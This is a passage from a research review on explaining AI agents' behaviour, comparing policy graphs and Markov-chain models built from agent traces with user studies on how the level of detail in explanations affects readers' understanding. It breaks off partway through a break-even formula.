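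The copy's score is the most convincing of these measures, because it tests whether the graph contains what the agent needs to succeed. But a copy can match the original's score while behaving differently. In the traffic-light example, a copy that confuses red with yellow earns as many points as the original, though it no longer always goes left on yellow. Gimenez-Abalos (2024) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, that if the copy performs as well as the original, the explanations must capture the same processes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues themselves warn that a copy that outperforms the original may have captured a different policy.

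*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) later moved from the game to driving, and modelled a self-driving car from 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The model's eleven predicates cover features such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead. Their values can combine in 122,880 ways, most of which would never occur on a road, and the recordings contain only about 33,000 moments. The researchers tried several lists of predicates and kept one that did well on the intention figures and produced few enough states for new observations to match old ones.

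Sometimes the data determine the level of detail. The recordings show where traffic lights are but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues had to assume every light was red. In their model, a car that rightly drives through a green light therefore looks the same as one that runs a red light.

### A graph built from labelled messages

Traces of language-model agents are longer, but they are easier to divide into steps because the agents call their tools by name. Cho and colleagues turn such traces into a graph in four steps:

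1. **Label each message.** Fixed rules pick out the name of the tool that the agent calls or, failing that, an action tag, a command or the type of message.
2. **Build a prefix tree.** Runs that start with the same labels share a branch until they diverge, so every distinct beginning of a run has its own state.
3. **Merge by last activity.** All states that come directly after the same label become one state.
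4. **Drop rare transitions.** A transition that occurs only once in all the traces is left out, unless it is the only way to leave its state.

With the tool as the label, the prefix tree for the invented agent that repaired the date bug has 14 states, one for the start and one after each command. Merging leaves seven, the start and one for each tool. The tree had no loops, but the merged graph does, because the three edits now share a state and so do the three test runs. The last step would remove the transition from testing to the final script, because the agent ran that script only once. The agent in the graph would then open another file after every test and never finish. With thousands of runs, a transition that occurs once really is unusual, though it may still be important.

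To test the graphs, Cho and colleagues set aside a fifth of the traces and replayed them on the graphs. Replay fitness is the share of a trace's steps for which the graph has a matching transition, averaged over the traces. Across twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers, the graphs had 7 to 43 states and a fitness of at least 0.997.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because whoever writes the labelling rules decides the size of the graph. The method always produces one state per label plus one for the start. In the dataset from the coding agent SWE-agent, the researchers had sorted 175 different commands into seven categories before applying the method.

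High fitness is also easy to get, because a graph with a single state that permits every action scores perfectly. One rival algorithm produced such a graph. Cho and colleagues therefore also checked what their graphs reject. On the datasets they tested, the graphs rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps. They were much worse at detecting a missing step. On a set of telephone-company support tasks, they accepted 39% of traces with one step deleted, which would matter if the missing step were, say, an identity check.

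Fitness also reveals little about what distinguishes one agent from another. Cho and colleagues compared the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks and concluded that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the language model does. Their better evidence is that a graph built from one model's runs replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness between 0.96 and 0.99. A graph built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs perfectly, but it was almost certain to fit them because it contained their transitions.

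The number of states in a graph doesn't reliably show how much there is to understand. The seven-state graph of 7,735 runs in phone apps covers 3,601 different paths, whereas the 25-state graph of 8,337 runs on websites covers only 827. The phone graph may be easier for someone who wants to know which button the agent presses next, but perhaps not for someone who wants to know how whole runs unfold.

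### When finer models predict worse

More states should allow better predictions, but each state also needs enough data. Cho and colleagues compared their graphs with those of RPNI, an older algorithm that also starts from a prefix tree and merges states. RPNI is designed to learn from forbidden sequences as well as permitted ones, but traces contain only sequences that happened. The researchers also stopped RPNI after two minutes, and on most datasets it had not finished. Its graphs had between 382 and 63,897 states.

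The test was to predict the agent's next step. The score was cross-entropy in bits per step, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the steps that occur. Averaged over five datasets, the small graphs scored 0.93 bits and the very large RPNI models 3.40. A predictor that used only how often each action occurs overall scored 2.44, which was better than the RPNI models. Most of the states in the RPNI models had occurred too rarely to give usable probabilities.

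RPNI is an extreme case, so its failure doesn't show that the smallest model is always best. Alergia is a fairer comparison. It merges two states only if the steps that follow them are statistically similar, so it can keep two states with the same label apart when the agent behaves differently after them. On the same traces, Alergia's graphs had one to six times as many states as those of Cho and colleagues, with about the same fitness.

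The researchers then used both kinds of graph to predict which runs would fail. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On the telephone-company tasks, the 43-state graph scored 0.923 and Alergia's 75-state graph scored 0.748. The difference was much smaller on websites (0.864 with 25 states against 0.844 with 149), and there was no difference on one set of desktop tasks. The extra states split the same observations into smaller groups, and how much this hurts prediction depends on how many observations there are.

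Some of the detail that merging removes is still useful. For SWE-agent, knowing the previous step reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 to 1.06 bits, and knowing the last two steps reduces it to 0.80, so a model that uses only the last step misses about a quarter of a bit of information. A statistical predictor that used the graph together with the last seven steps lowered the average over the five datasets from 0.93 to 0.73 bits. Using more history helps if the method can handle sparse data, but a graph with a separate state for every history can't.

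### Choosing the labels

The labels determine the size of the graph, so choosing them sets its level of detail. Cho and colleagues tried four levels. The coarsest records only who sent each message, such as the user, the assistant or a tool. The others add the type of content, the action or the name of the tool. A builder can't use fitness to choose among these levels, because it was at least 0.999 at every level on the two datasets the paper reports in full, even for a version of the SWE-agent data with only two labels.

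The levels of detail differ a little more in how well they predict failure. The researchers' standard labels did at least as well as the coarsest ones on ten of twelve datasets, but only on four was the gain 0.05 AUROC or more, with a maximum of 0.20. On those four, the coarsest set had three or fewer labels. One of the four is the phone-app dataset, where the last label of a run records whether the run succeeded, so any gain there is meaningless. The other three are customer-service datasets, in which it matters which tool the agent used.

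Although the test used four levels of detail, the three finer ones came out identical on both datasets reported in full, so it effectively compared only very coarse labels with one finer kind. The results show that a builder can go too far in merging tools, but not whether a dozen labels are better than thirty.

A six-state graph of airline customer service has two clear loops. In one, the assistant calls a tool and gets a result, and in the other, the assistant and the customer exchange messages. Failed runs averaged 4.2 turns of conversation, and successful runs averaged 2.8. The 18-state version separates the tools, so it can show which database the assistant keeps querying, but a reader has to find the two loops among many more arrows.

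A builder can merge labels that have a similar relation to success, rather than labels that look alike. Cho and colleagues did this with the information bottleneck, choosing groups that preserve information about the run's outcome. They grouped the labels into two to six larger states, then grouped those states into two or three phases. Across eight datasets, the average score for failure prediction rose from 0.679 with the original labels to 0.722 with the groups. The largest gain was 0.143, on a set of safety tests, and there was no gain on the SWE-agent dataset. The researchers list the best number of groups and the best β for each dataset, so part of the gain may come from trying several settings.

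The details that separate success from failure also differ between agents. Successful SWE-agent runs used only 9 of the 25 states, while failed runs used all of them, so a builder who removed rare states would remove much of the visible difference. All 16 extra states are unusual variants of tool output, however, and some of them may reflect the labelling more than the agent. In the customer-service datasets, successful and failed runs went through the same states and transitions, and only the frequencies differed. A graph of those runs without probabilities on its arrows would not show the difference.

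Extra information about each state can help without making the graph larger. In failed runs, 49% of the messages in which SWE-agent edited code contained errors, compared with 37% in successful runs. A predictor that used this kind of information about each state, including message lengths, had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.771 for one that used only the sequence of labels. The gain is small, but the error rates may also help a developer decide where to look for problems.

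### Categories chosen by a language model

Cho and colleagues had to write labelling rules for every dataset. In the system ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a language model to do this. The model reads a batch of runs and proposes categories for what the agent did and what it learned from the result. The model then merges categories that mean nearly the same and assigns one pair of categories to every step. Alergia learns a Markov chain from these simplified traces, which is a graph whose arrows give the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

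Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recovered models from the recorded actions of a security-testing agent that looks for ways to gain administrator rights on deliberately flawed practice computers. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 steps on each of 12 computers. One of the resulting models has 57 states. Its exact probabilities should be given little weight, because 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, which gives an average of at most about seven observations per state, compared with thousands in the SWE-agent graph of Cho and colleagues.

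The models contain a lot of exploration that has little to do with the result, so the researchers cut them down afterwards, a step known as slicing. In the 57-state model, they kept only the paths from the start to success and removed the loops, which left seven states. The shorter model shows that the agent always explores first and that one particular discovery is decisive.

Another method reduced a 41-state model, also to seven states. It kept the most probable transitions out of each state, removed every state from which the agent could no longer succeed, and merged states that lie on a common loop. Two of the seven states stand for groups of 2 and 11 original states. Reading one particular file was important for success. This step has its own state in the short model, but it also occurs inside one of the merged groups, and a reader would take that whole group for routine exploration.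 The method merges states because the agent moves back and forth between them, regardless of whether they matter.

Both slicing methods also keep what leads to success, so they suit a reader who wants to know how the agent solves the task but are of little help to a developer who wants to know why it fails or wastes time. On another of the computers, the full model shows that after finding the decisive information, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. A model limited to the shortest successful paths would leave out this extra exploration, which a developer needs to see to make the agent faster.

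### Language models as readers

Researchers can use a language model in place of a human reader, giving it a behaviour model as text and measuring how well it does on a task. This comes closer to testing understanding than counting the behaviour model's states does. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to predict the next step at 1,095 points in customer-service runs for an online shop. Each time, it saw the run so far and one of several descriptions of earlier runs.

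| Description given to the reader | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Typical sequences from successful runs | 52.9% |
| Current state, its transitions and the full graph | 52.2% |
| The same, with common continuations added | 49.2% |
| Full graph from successful runs only | 50.3% |
| Probabilities of the next step and the 15 most common continuations | 65.1% |

Any description helped a lot, but the full graph was no better than a list of typical sequences. The best format keeps only the part of the graph that can follow from the current state. The reader probably did worse with the 49.2% version because it had to search the whole graph for the few relevant lines. The continuations of several steps were not the cause, since the best format includes them too.

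Cho and colleagues chose the format on this same dataset, so 65.1% is probably a little high. The format also beat the typical sequences on the seven other datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. But the comparison with the full graph covers only the online shop, and the formats differ in wording as well as length.

Even with the best format, the language model missed some of the information it was given. A program that picks the most frequent next step from the same kind of graph was right 72.6% of the time on a larger sample from the shop. On the telephone-company tasks, the program was right 61.8% of the time and the language model 45.6%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the language model could have done about as well as the program by copying the top line of its description. On SWE-agent's runs, the language model was right 70.5% of the time and the program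 65.7%, perhaps because the language model also used the earlier steps of the run.

An agent can also be the reader of a summary of its own past. Most language-model agents reread their entire history before every action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a short record, which a small program updates after each step. They searched for programs that keep the record short while meeting this condition:

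J(short record) ≥ (1 − ε) × J(full history)

J is the agent's expected success, and ε is the share of it that the researchers are willing to lose. The records cut the agent's average input by up to 71% on one set of text-based tasks and up to 57% on another. Success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the records than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so there is no sign of a loss.

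This weighs length against usefulness cleanly, because the reader, the task and the permitted loss are all fixed in advance. But Chittepu and colleagues deliberately accept a record that leads the agent to act differently, as long as it succeeds about as often. They also prove that the record can never be shorter, and may have to be longer, under the stricter demand that the agent keep choosing its actions in nearly the same way. A record that is good enough to act on may therefore be too short to explain what the agent did when it had its full history.

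### Does a stronger reader gain more from detail?

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned their Markov chains into advice of different lengths for two small Mistral language models of different ability, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models then attempted the security tests themselves. The short guide had two or three steps, while the longer one had a general strategy, up to five concrete steps and suggestions for exploring. Each model made five attempts on each of the 12 computers with each kind of advice.

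| Advice | Successes in 60 runs, 8B model | Successes in 60 runs, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (5.0%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| Most common successful path | 1 (1.7%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Short guide | 5 (8.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| More verbose guide | 5 (8.3%) | 13 (21.7%) |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 (28.3%) | 23 (38.3%) |

The 8B model did no better with the longer guide, while the 14B model nearly doubled its successes. These numbers are too small to show that detail helps only a reader with the capacity to use it. If the two guides were equally good for the 14B model, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more successes about one time in five. The attempts also aren't independent, since five were made on each computer. All the 8B model's successes with either guide came from the same computer, which it solved five times out of five. Counted by computer, the 14B model solved two with the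 short guide and four with the longer one.

Another language model wrote both guides, and the longer one includes material that the short one lacks. So even a firm result would not show that length alone made the difference. The idea that stronger readers benefit more from detail is plausible and compatible with the results, but they are weak evidence for it.

Giving one suggestion at a time has a much clearer advantage. The 8B model succeeded 17 times instead of 5, and on four computers instead of one. A program follows the run in the full Markov chain, works out the current state and passes on a single next step. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had noticed that small models lose their place in a list of instructions. The method also gives feedback on the last step and prevents repetition, so the shorter message is only one possible reason for the improvement.

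The best format in the online-shop test also shows only what can follow from the current state. In both cases the reader sees a small part of the detailed model at a time, so a builder might not have to choose one level of detail for everything. Showing one part at a time works when a program can tell which state is relevant, as it can during a run. It is less helpful to a reader who wants an overview of the agent or doesn't yet know where to look.

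It is not known whether people would respond the same way. Unlike a language model, a person can get tired or skip a page out of boredom. A person can also take in the shape of a graph at a glance, which a language model reading it as text cannot. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had not yet run their planned user studies when they published, and they list as an open question whether a behaviour model should cover all of the behaviour coarsely or part of it in fine detail.

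## Experiments on how detail affects readers' understanding

Researchers measure what people gain from detail by testing them after they read an explanation. Most of these experiments use systems far simpler than a coding agent, such as a music recommender, a short list of rules or a formula for apartment prices. A simple system lets researchers change one kind of detail at a time and know the right answer to every question, but participants never read anything as long as a real coding agent's trace.

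### One music recommender, four explanations

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately, with 17 people who had no background in computer science. Each person named five artists, and a program then recommended up to eight songs. The program first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and took 20 artists from their lists. It then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists. A decision tree is a series of questions, here about features such as a song's loudness or tempo, that leads to a prediction. The more trees predicted that the participant would like a song, the higher the program ranked it.

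The participants had an explanation on paper while they listened to the songs, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it. Every explanation listed all the features the program could use, but the rest of its content came in four versions.

| Version | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
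|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored understanding by subtracting each person's wrong statements about the program from the right ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Readers of the full version got three of the four highest scores, with a maximum of 8.4. Most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom, and readers of the sound but incomplete version also did badly. In the final questionnaire, only readers of the full version correctly described how the program chose songs. The researchers had expected the full version to overwhelm people and the medium version to strike the best balance.

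Completeness seems to have helped more than soundness. When naming the features the program used, readers of the two complete versions were right 5.5 times and wrong 4.6 times on average. The other readers were right 4.3 times and wrong 6.3 times.

An explanation that is sound but incomplete may even do harm. Readers of the two sound versions expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 times for everyone else. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the sample of trees distracted readers from the flow chart, because readers of the sound versions looked at the chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for readers of the complete but unsound version. But the sound but incomplete version had no flow chart. If the average of 0.8 includes its four readers, the four readers of the full version looked at the chart about 1.6 times each, which is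 more than 1.4 and so gives no sign of distraction.

With four or five people per version and no statistical tests, one unusually attentive person could change how the versions ranked. The medium version also had no flow chart, so it wasn't halfway between the others in every respect. The flow chart showed how the program found artists, and the score counted statements about that process. So the study may show the value of one good overview page more than the value of completeness in general.

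### A score for benefit minus cost

Kulesza and colleagues also asked whether the explanations were worth the trouble. They drew on the attention investment model, a theory that people will use a costly explanation only if they expect it to pay off. Their score combines five questionnaire answers, each on a 21-point scale:

net benefit = (worth the effort + would do it again) − (mental demand + effort + frustration)

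The first answer is about whether better recommendations would justify the time spent, and the second is about whether the person would spend as long learning about another recommender. The complete but unsound version scored highest, with more than three times the score of each of the medium version and the sound but incomplete version. The full version came second.

The score is a seriously flawed measure of reading effort against benefit. It subtracts three drawbacks from two benefits, so a result of zero has no particular meaning. It also counts effort twice, because people already consider effort when they answer whether something was "worth the effort". Most importantly, it measures benefit by readers' opinions rather than by testing their understanding. The version with the best score produced worse understanding than the full version, so a designer who relied on the score alone would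 choose the wrong explanation for anyone who needs to understand the program. Kulesza and colleagues recommend starting with the full version and reducing soundness, but not completeness, only if users don't find the full version worth reading.

Making an explanation less sound can also reduce readers' trust in it. The three people with the least trust in their explanations had all read the complete but unsound version. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up while the program seemed to ignore everything else. These readers were right to be suspicious, since the program used many features. But they also rated the explanation as incomplete, although it covered as much of the process as the full version did. Across all participants, ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points out of 21. A reader who notices one oversimplification may therefore stop believing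 the parts that are true.

### Removing details or grouping them

The medium and unsound versions replaced the program's real reasoning with something simpler. A less drastic way to shorten an explanation is to keep the reasoning and omit only what doesn't affect the result. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this, removing details and clustering them.

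Their explanations come from answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver works out what follows from them. In their example, a flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud. It has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. The rules have to classify three flowers:

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
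| 1 | Spiky | Water | Larger than the leaves | Yes |
| 2 | Spiky | Mud | Smaller than the leaves | No |
| 3 | Spiky | Sand | Larger than the leaves | No |

All three flowers have spiky leaves, so spikiness can't explain why only one has a scent, and the explanation can omit it. Water and mud have the same consequence, so the explanation can cluster them as "water or mud". The shorter rule is that a flower has a scent if it grows in water or mud and its head is larger than its leaves.

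Details are irrelevant, on Saribatur and colleagues' definition, if there is a simplification m that satisfies this equation for every case F in a chosen set:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

P is the rules, F is the facts about one case, and AS is the conclusions the solver derives from both. As with causal abstraction, simplifying before solving must give the same result as simplifying afterwards, but this condition covers a list of ordinary cases instead of interventions.

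Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on the choice of cases. Suppose someone adds a flower with smooth leaves that grows in water and has a large head. Under the full rules it has no scent, but under the short rule it has one. Leaving leaves out of the rule was safe only while every flower had spiky ones. Clustering water and mud is safer in this example because, whatever flowers are added, the two habitats matter only through the need for water.

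In the experiment, participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with explanations and then judged six new cases without explanations. One group read full explanations, a second read clustered ones, a third read explanations with the irrelevant details removed, and a fourth read explanations that combined both methods.

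Clustering led to more accurate answers than the full explanations did (p = 0.009), and so did combining clustering with removal (p = 0.016). Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations were equally good. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People with the combined version answered faster than those with full explanations (p = 0.018) or clustering alone (p = 0.017). Neither confidence (p = 0.19) nor ratings of how useful the explanations were differed significantly between the groups, so readers seem not to have noticed any benefit from the simpler explanations.

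The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak. The overall test for any difference between the four groups gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for pairs of groups also appear uncorrected for the number of pairs. The common Bonferroni correction for six pairs would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and neither gain would then be significant.

Random assignment also produced very unequal groups, with 44 people in the combined group, 19 each in the full and clustered groups, and 15 in the removal group. With so few people in the removal group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of removal. The group sizes add up to 97, but the paper gives a sample of 99, and subtracting the five exclusions from the 103 people who finished gives 98.

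Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removal is what makes readers faster, but readers given removal alone were not significantly faster than those given the full explanations. Their better evidence is that people were faster with clustering and removal together than with clustering alone. The participants no longer had the explanations when they answered, so the times measure how quickly they applied what they remembered, not how much effort the reading took. That speed matters for someone who studies a behaviour model once and then works without it.

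### Length, new concepts and calculation

Other experiments come closer to measuring reading effort, because readers could see the explanation while they answered. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules that supposedly predicted which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, chosen so that nobody could use outside knowledge. Readers used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

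The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of new concepts from 1 to 5. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. It is either named and defined separately or written out in full each time. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer, as a range across the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds per answer |
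|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's result | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming concepts separately instead of spelling them out | 7.9 to 13 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

Adding a new concept therefore slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines. The experiment's design explains part of this difference, because readers could scan the lines for the one that applied and skip the rest, but they needed every new concept to reach the answer. Extra detail may add little reading time when readers can see at once that they don't need it.

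The difficulty caused by new names is more surprising, because breaking a long rule into named parts is standard advice. Lage and colleagues suggest it arose because readers had to look at both the definition and the rule that used it. This matters for behaviour models, since merging commands into a state called "searching" also gives the reader a new term to learn. But each question was about a different alien, so readers had little chance to get used to a concept. Someone who meets "searching" on every page of a report has to learn it only once. Saribatur and colleagues' clusters, which seemed to help, had no new names, and the explanation just listed "water or mud".

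None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took more time instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 recruits. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions and might well have made more mistakes with the longer rules.

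Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured size by the number of operations needed to get from an input to an answer. Looking up a value, comparing two numbers and adding two numbers each count as one operation. They gave 1,000 people three kinds of model: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and a small neural network. Participants worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to that input. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

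| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the 54% for the neural network is no better than chance. People clearly took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. The abstract also reports that accuracy falls as operations increase, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The operation counts for logistic regressions and neural networks didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a harder kind of model.

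The number of operations can vary between inputs to the same model, a difference that the model's size doesn't show. In one of Slack and colleagues' trees, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32, because the second path is twice as deep. The reader of a tree follows one path and can ignore the other branches. Similarly, someone who only wants to know what an agent does after a failed test can ignore most of its graph.

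### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, which tested how well they could work out what a system would do and, separately, how well they noticed when it was wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that used either eight features of an apartment or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the numbers in the formula, for example that each bathroom added $350,000, while others could not see how it worked. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments and, for all the ordinary ones, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

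In the first experiment, people guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first two columns of figures are for ten ordinary apartments. The last column is for a made-up 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high.

| Formula | Average error in guessing its prediction | Average error in own estimate | Own estimate for the odd apartment |
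|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| None | n/a | $331,000 | n/a |

People predicted the formula's price best when the formula was short and visible. When they could see all eight features of a longer formula, they did worse than people who saw no numbers. But being able to predict the formula hardly improved people's own estimates. Those estimates were far better with any of the four presentations than with no formula, and they differed little between presentations. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better still by accepting the formula's price.

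For the unusual apartment, people who saw the model's formula gave estimates closer to its mistaken price than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the formula to help people catch such errors. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the United States, and got the same result.

The researchers offer two explanations for the disadvantage of visible numbers. The numbers may have drawn attention away from the strange combination of rooms. Alternatively, people who could predict the formula's price well had just written down that excessive price, and may have stayed close to it in their own estimates. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the formula, and the disadvantage disappeared. That result fits both explanations.

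The fourth experiment left out the step in which people guessed the formula's prediction, so they had no guess of their own to stay close to. Without a warning, people who saw the numbers still gave the odd apartment a higher average estimate ($1.43 million) than people who didn't ($1.32 million). A short note that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms brought both averages down to $1.27 million. These results make distraction the more likely cause, though the researchers did not directly observe what people looked at.

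Even the two-feature formula, which is about as short as an explanation can be, made people worse at noticing the mistake, so we shouldn't conclude that a shorter behaviour model is always better. Pointing to the unusual fact helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could hide a model's details until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

### Summaries of how an agent acts

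Readers can see everything in a formula, but they usually see only a selection from an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several kinds of selection, including short sequences of behaviour, critical states, and milestones that the agent tries to reach. Other explanations merge states into a graph, much like the policy graphs in the kitchen game.

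*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that end users interpreted the policies of trained agents correctly 80% of the time with such graphs, compared with 10% with the next best method. That 10% is so low that the other format probably didn't suit the questions at all. The result therefore shows how much the choice of format can matter, but not how many states a graph should have.

Separate graphs are less helpful when readers must combine them to find an answer. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. Each person used two kinds of summary. One was a new type designed for teams, and the other placed a separate graph for each agent side by side, with the agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. People did better with the team summary. With the separate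 graphs, they had to compare the graphs to work out which agents cooperated, and adding more states to each graph would not have removed that work.

Some explanations take so much effort that readers give up on them. *Why?* (2021) compared a visual display of an agent's policy with explanations in text. On two of three tasks, people took much longer with the text than with the display (98 seconds against 40, and 87 against 59). On the third there was no difference. Several people gave up on the text, and one said, "I felt like giving up while doing the tasks". The averages include only those who finished, so they understate how demanding the text was. Reporting times only for readers who finish can make a long explanation look better than it is.

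The usefulness of a short summary also depends on how readers generalise from it. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people saw an agent's actions in a few states and predicted its actions in others. Readers can do this in at least two ways. They can copy the action from the most similar example, or they can infer the agent's goal and work out which action would achieve it. In computer simulations, predictions were more accurate when the method for choosing the examples matched the method for generalising from them. Two summaries of equal length can therefore differ in usefulness, and a designer needs to know how readers will generalise to tell which is better.

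Summaries written by language models are a newer alternative. In *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), 75.5% of participants preferred such summaries to explanations made of recorded demonstrations. This doesn't establish that they understood the summaries better, since earlier experiments found that readers can be satisfied but badly informed. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes a further task, in which people matched summaries to three agents, one that pursued a goal, one that was short-sighted and one that moved at random. This tests understanding more directly, but the agents are so different that even a very coarse summary might be enough to tell them apart. The task also can't show whether a reader could predict what the goal-directed agent does next.

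### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to contradict each other. More detail helped users of the music recommender, slowed down people reading about alien diets and distracted people pricing apartments. Differences in the readers' tasks explain much of the disagreement. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to describe how a program works, which is hard to do for a stage that the explanation leaves out. Lage and colleagues asked people to apply rules to one case, for which most of the lines were unnecessary. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the formula's output and the worst at spotting its mistake, so the same explanation can be good for one task and bad for another.

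In the experiments on explanation length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would matter than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Adding eight lines to an explanation made a smaller difference. Developers often ask "what if" questions of this kind, such as what an agent would have done if a test had passed. A level of detail that is comfortable for looking up the agent's next action may be too much for answering them.

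The kind of detail also matters, and counting words or states doesn't capture it. An extra line that a reader can skip adds about a second, whereas a concept the reader must learn adds six. Removing a fact that is true of every case means the reader needn't remember it, while clustering shows the reader that two different facts have the same effect. This may be why clustering improved accuracy in the flower experiment and removal alone did not, if that difference is real.

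Readers' prior knowledge can help or mislead them. Every user of the music recommender had a complete list of the features it could use, yet each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. They filled the gaps with what they themselves listen for in a song. Nobody has such expectations about aliens, so the experiments with aliens may underestimate the harm that omissions do. But the people who priced apartments needed outside knowledge to see that three bathrooms in a small apartment are odd, because nothing in the formula indicated it.

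People also differ in how they use an explanation. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with an AI system's help. Some explanations showed which facts about the applicant had influenced the AI's answer, and others summarised how the AI decides in general. When the AI was right, explanations of the individual case raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%. When the AI was right but its confidence was low, this corresponds to a rise in correct decisions from about 49% to 59%.

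When the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect depended on the reader's need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Explanations of the single case reduced the copying of wrong answers from about 28% to 11% among people with a low score, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people with a high score. This is evidence against the idea that people who enjoy hard thinking always gain more from such explanations, but it is weak because it comes from only 133 decisions (p = 0.041). The reported rates are also hard to reconcile with the statistical model in the same paper, which implies that people in the job-screening task copied between 62% and 81% of such wrong answers. The model does match the reported direction of each effect.

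Simplifying can't help much if the original was already simple. Saribatur and colleagues give this as one possible reason why removal didn't improve accuracy. Their full explanation of a slow-growing cactus is seven short lines, which most readers can probably follow without help. At the other extreme, people in Slack and colleagues' study gave consistently poor answers about the largest neural networks, which had more than 100 operations. Turning a coding agent's very long trace into a small graph, which helped people find particular runs, should help readers far more than shortening a seven-line explanation. A builder deciding whether to cut a 43-state graph to 20 states faces a case somewhere in between, and none of these experiments tested how well people read the same agent's graph at those two sizes.

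## Experiments that weigh the effort of reading against its benefit

A 43-state graph takes longer to read than a 20-state one but may prevent a mistake. Choosing between them requires measuring the reader's time and the mistake in a common unit, and money is the simplest. Reading is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the value of the time it takes.

### A break-even rule

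As a formula, reading pays if

p × q × L > t × w

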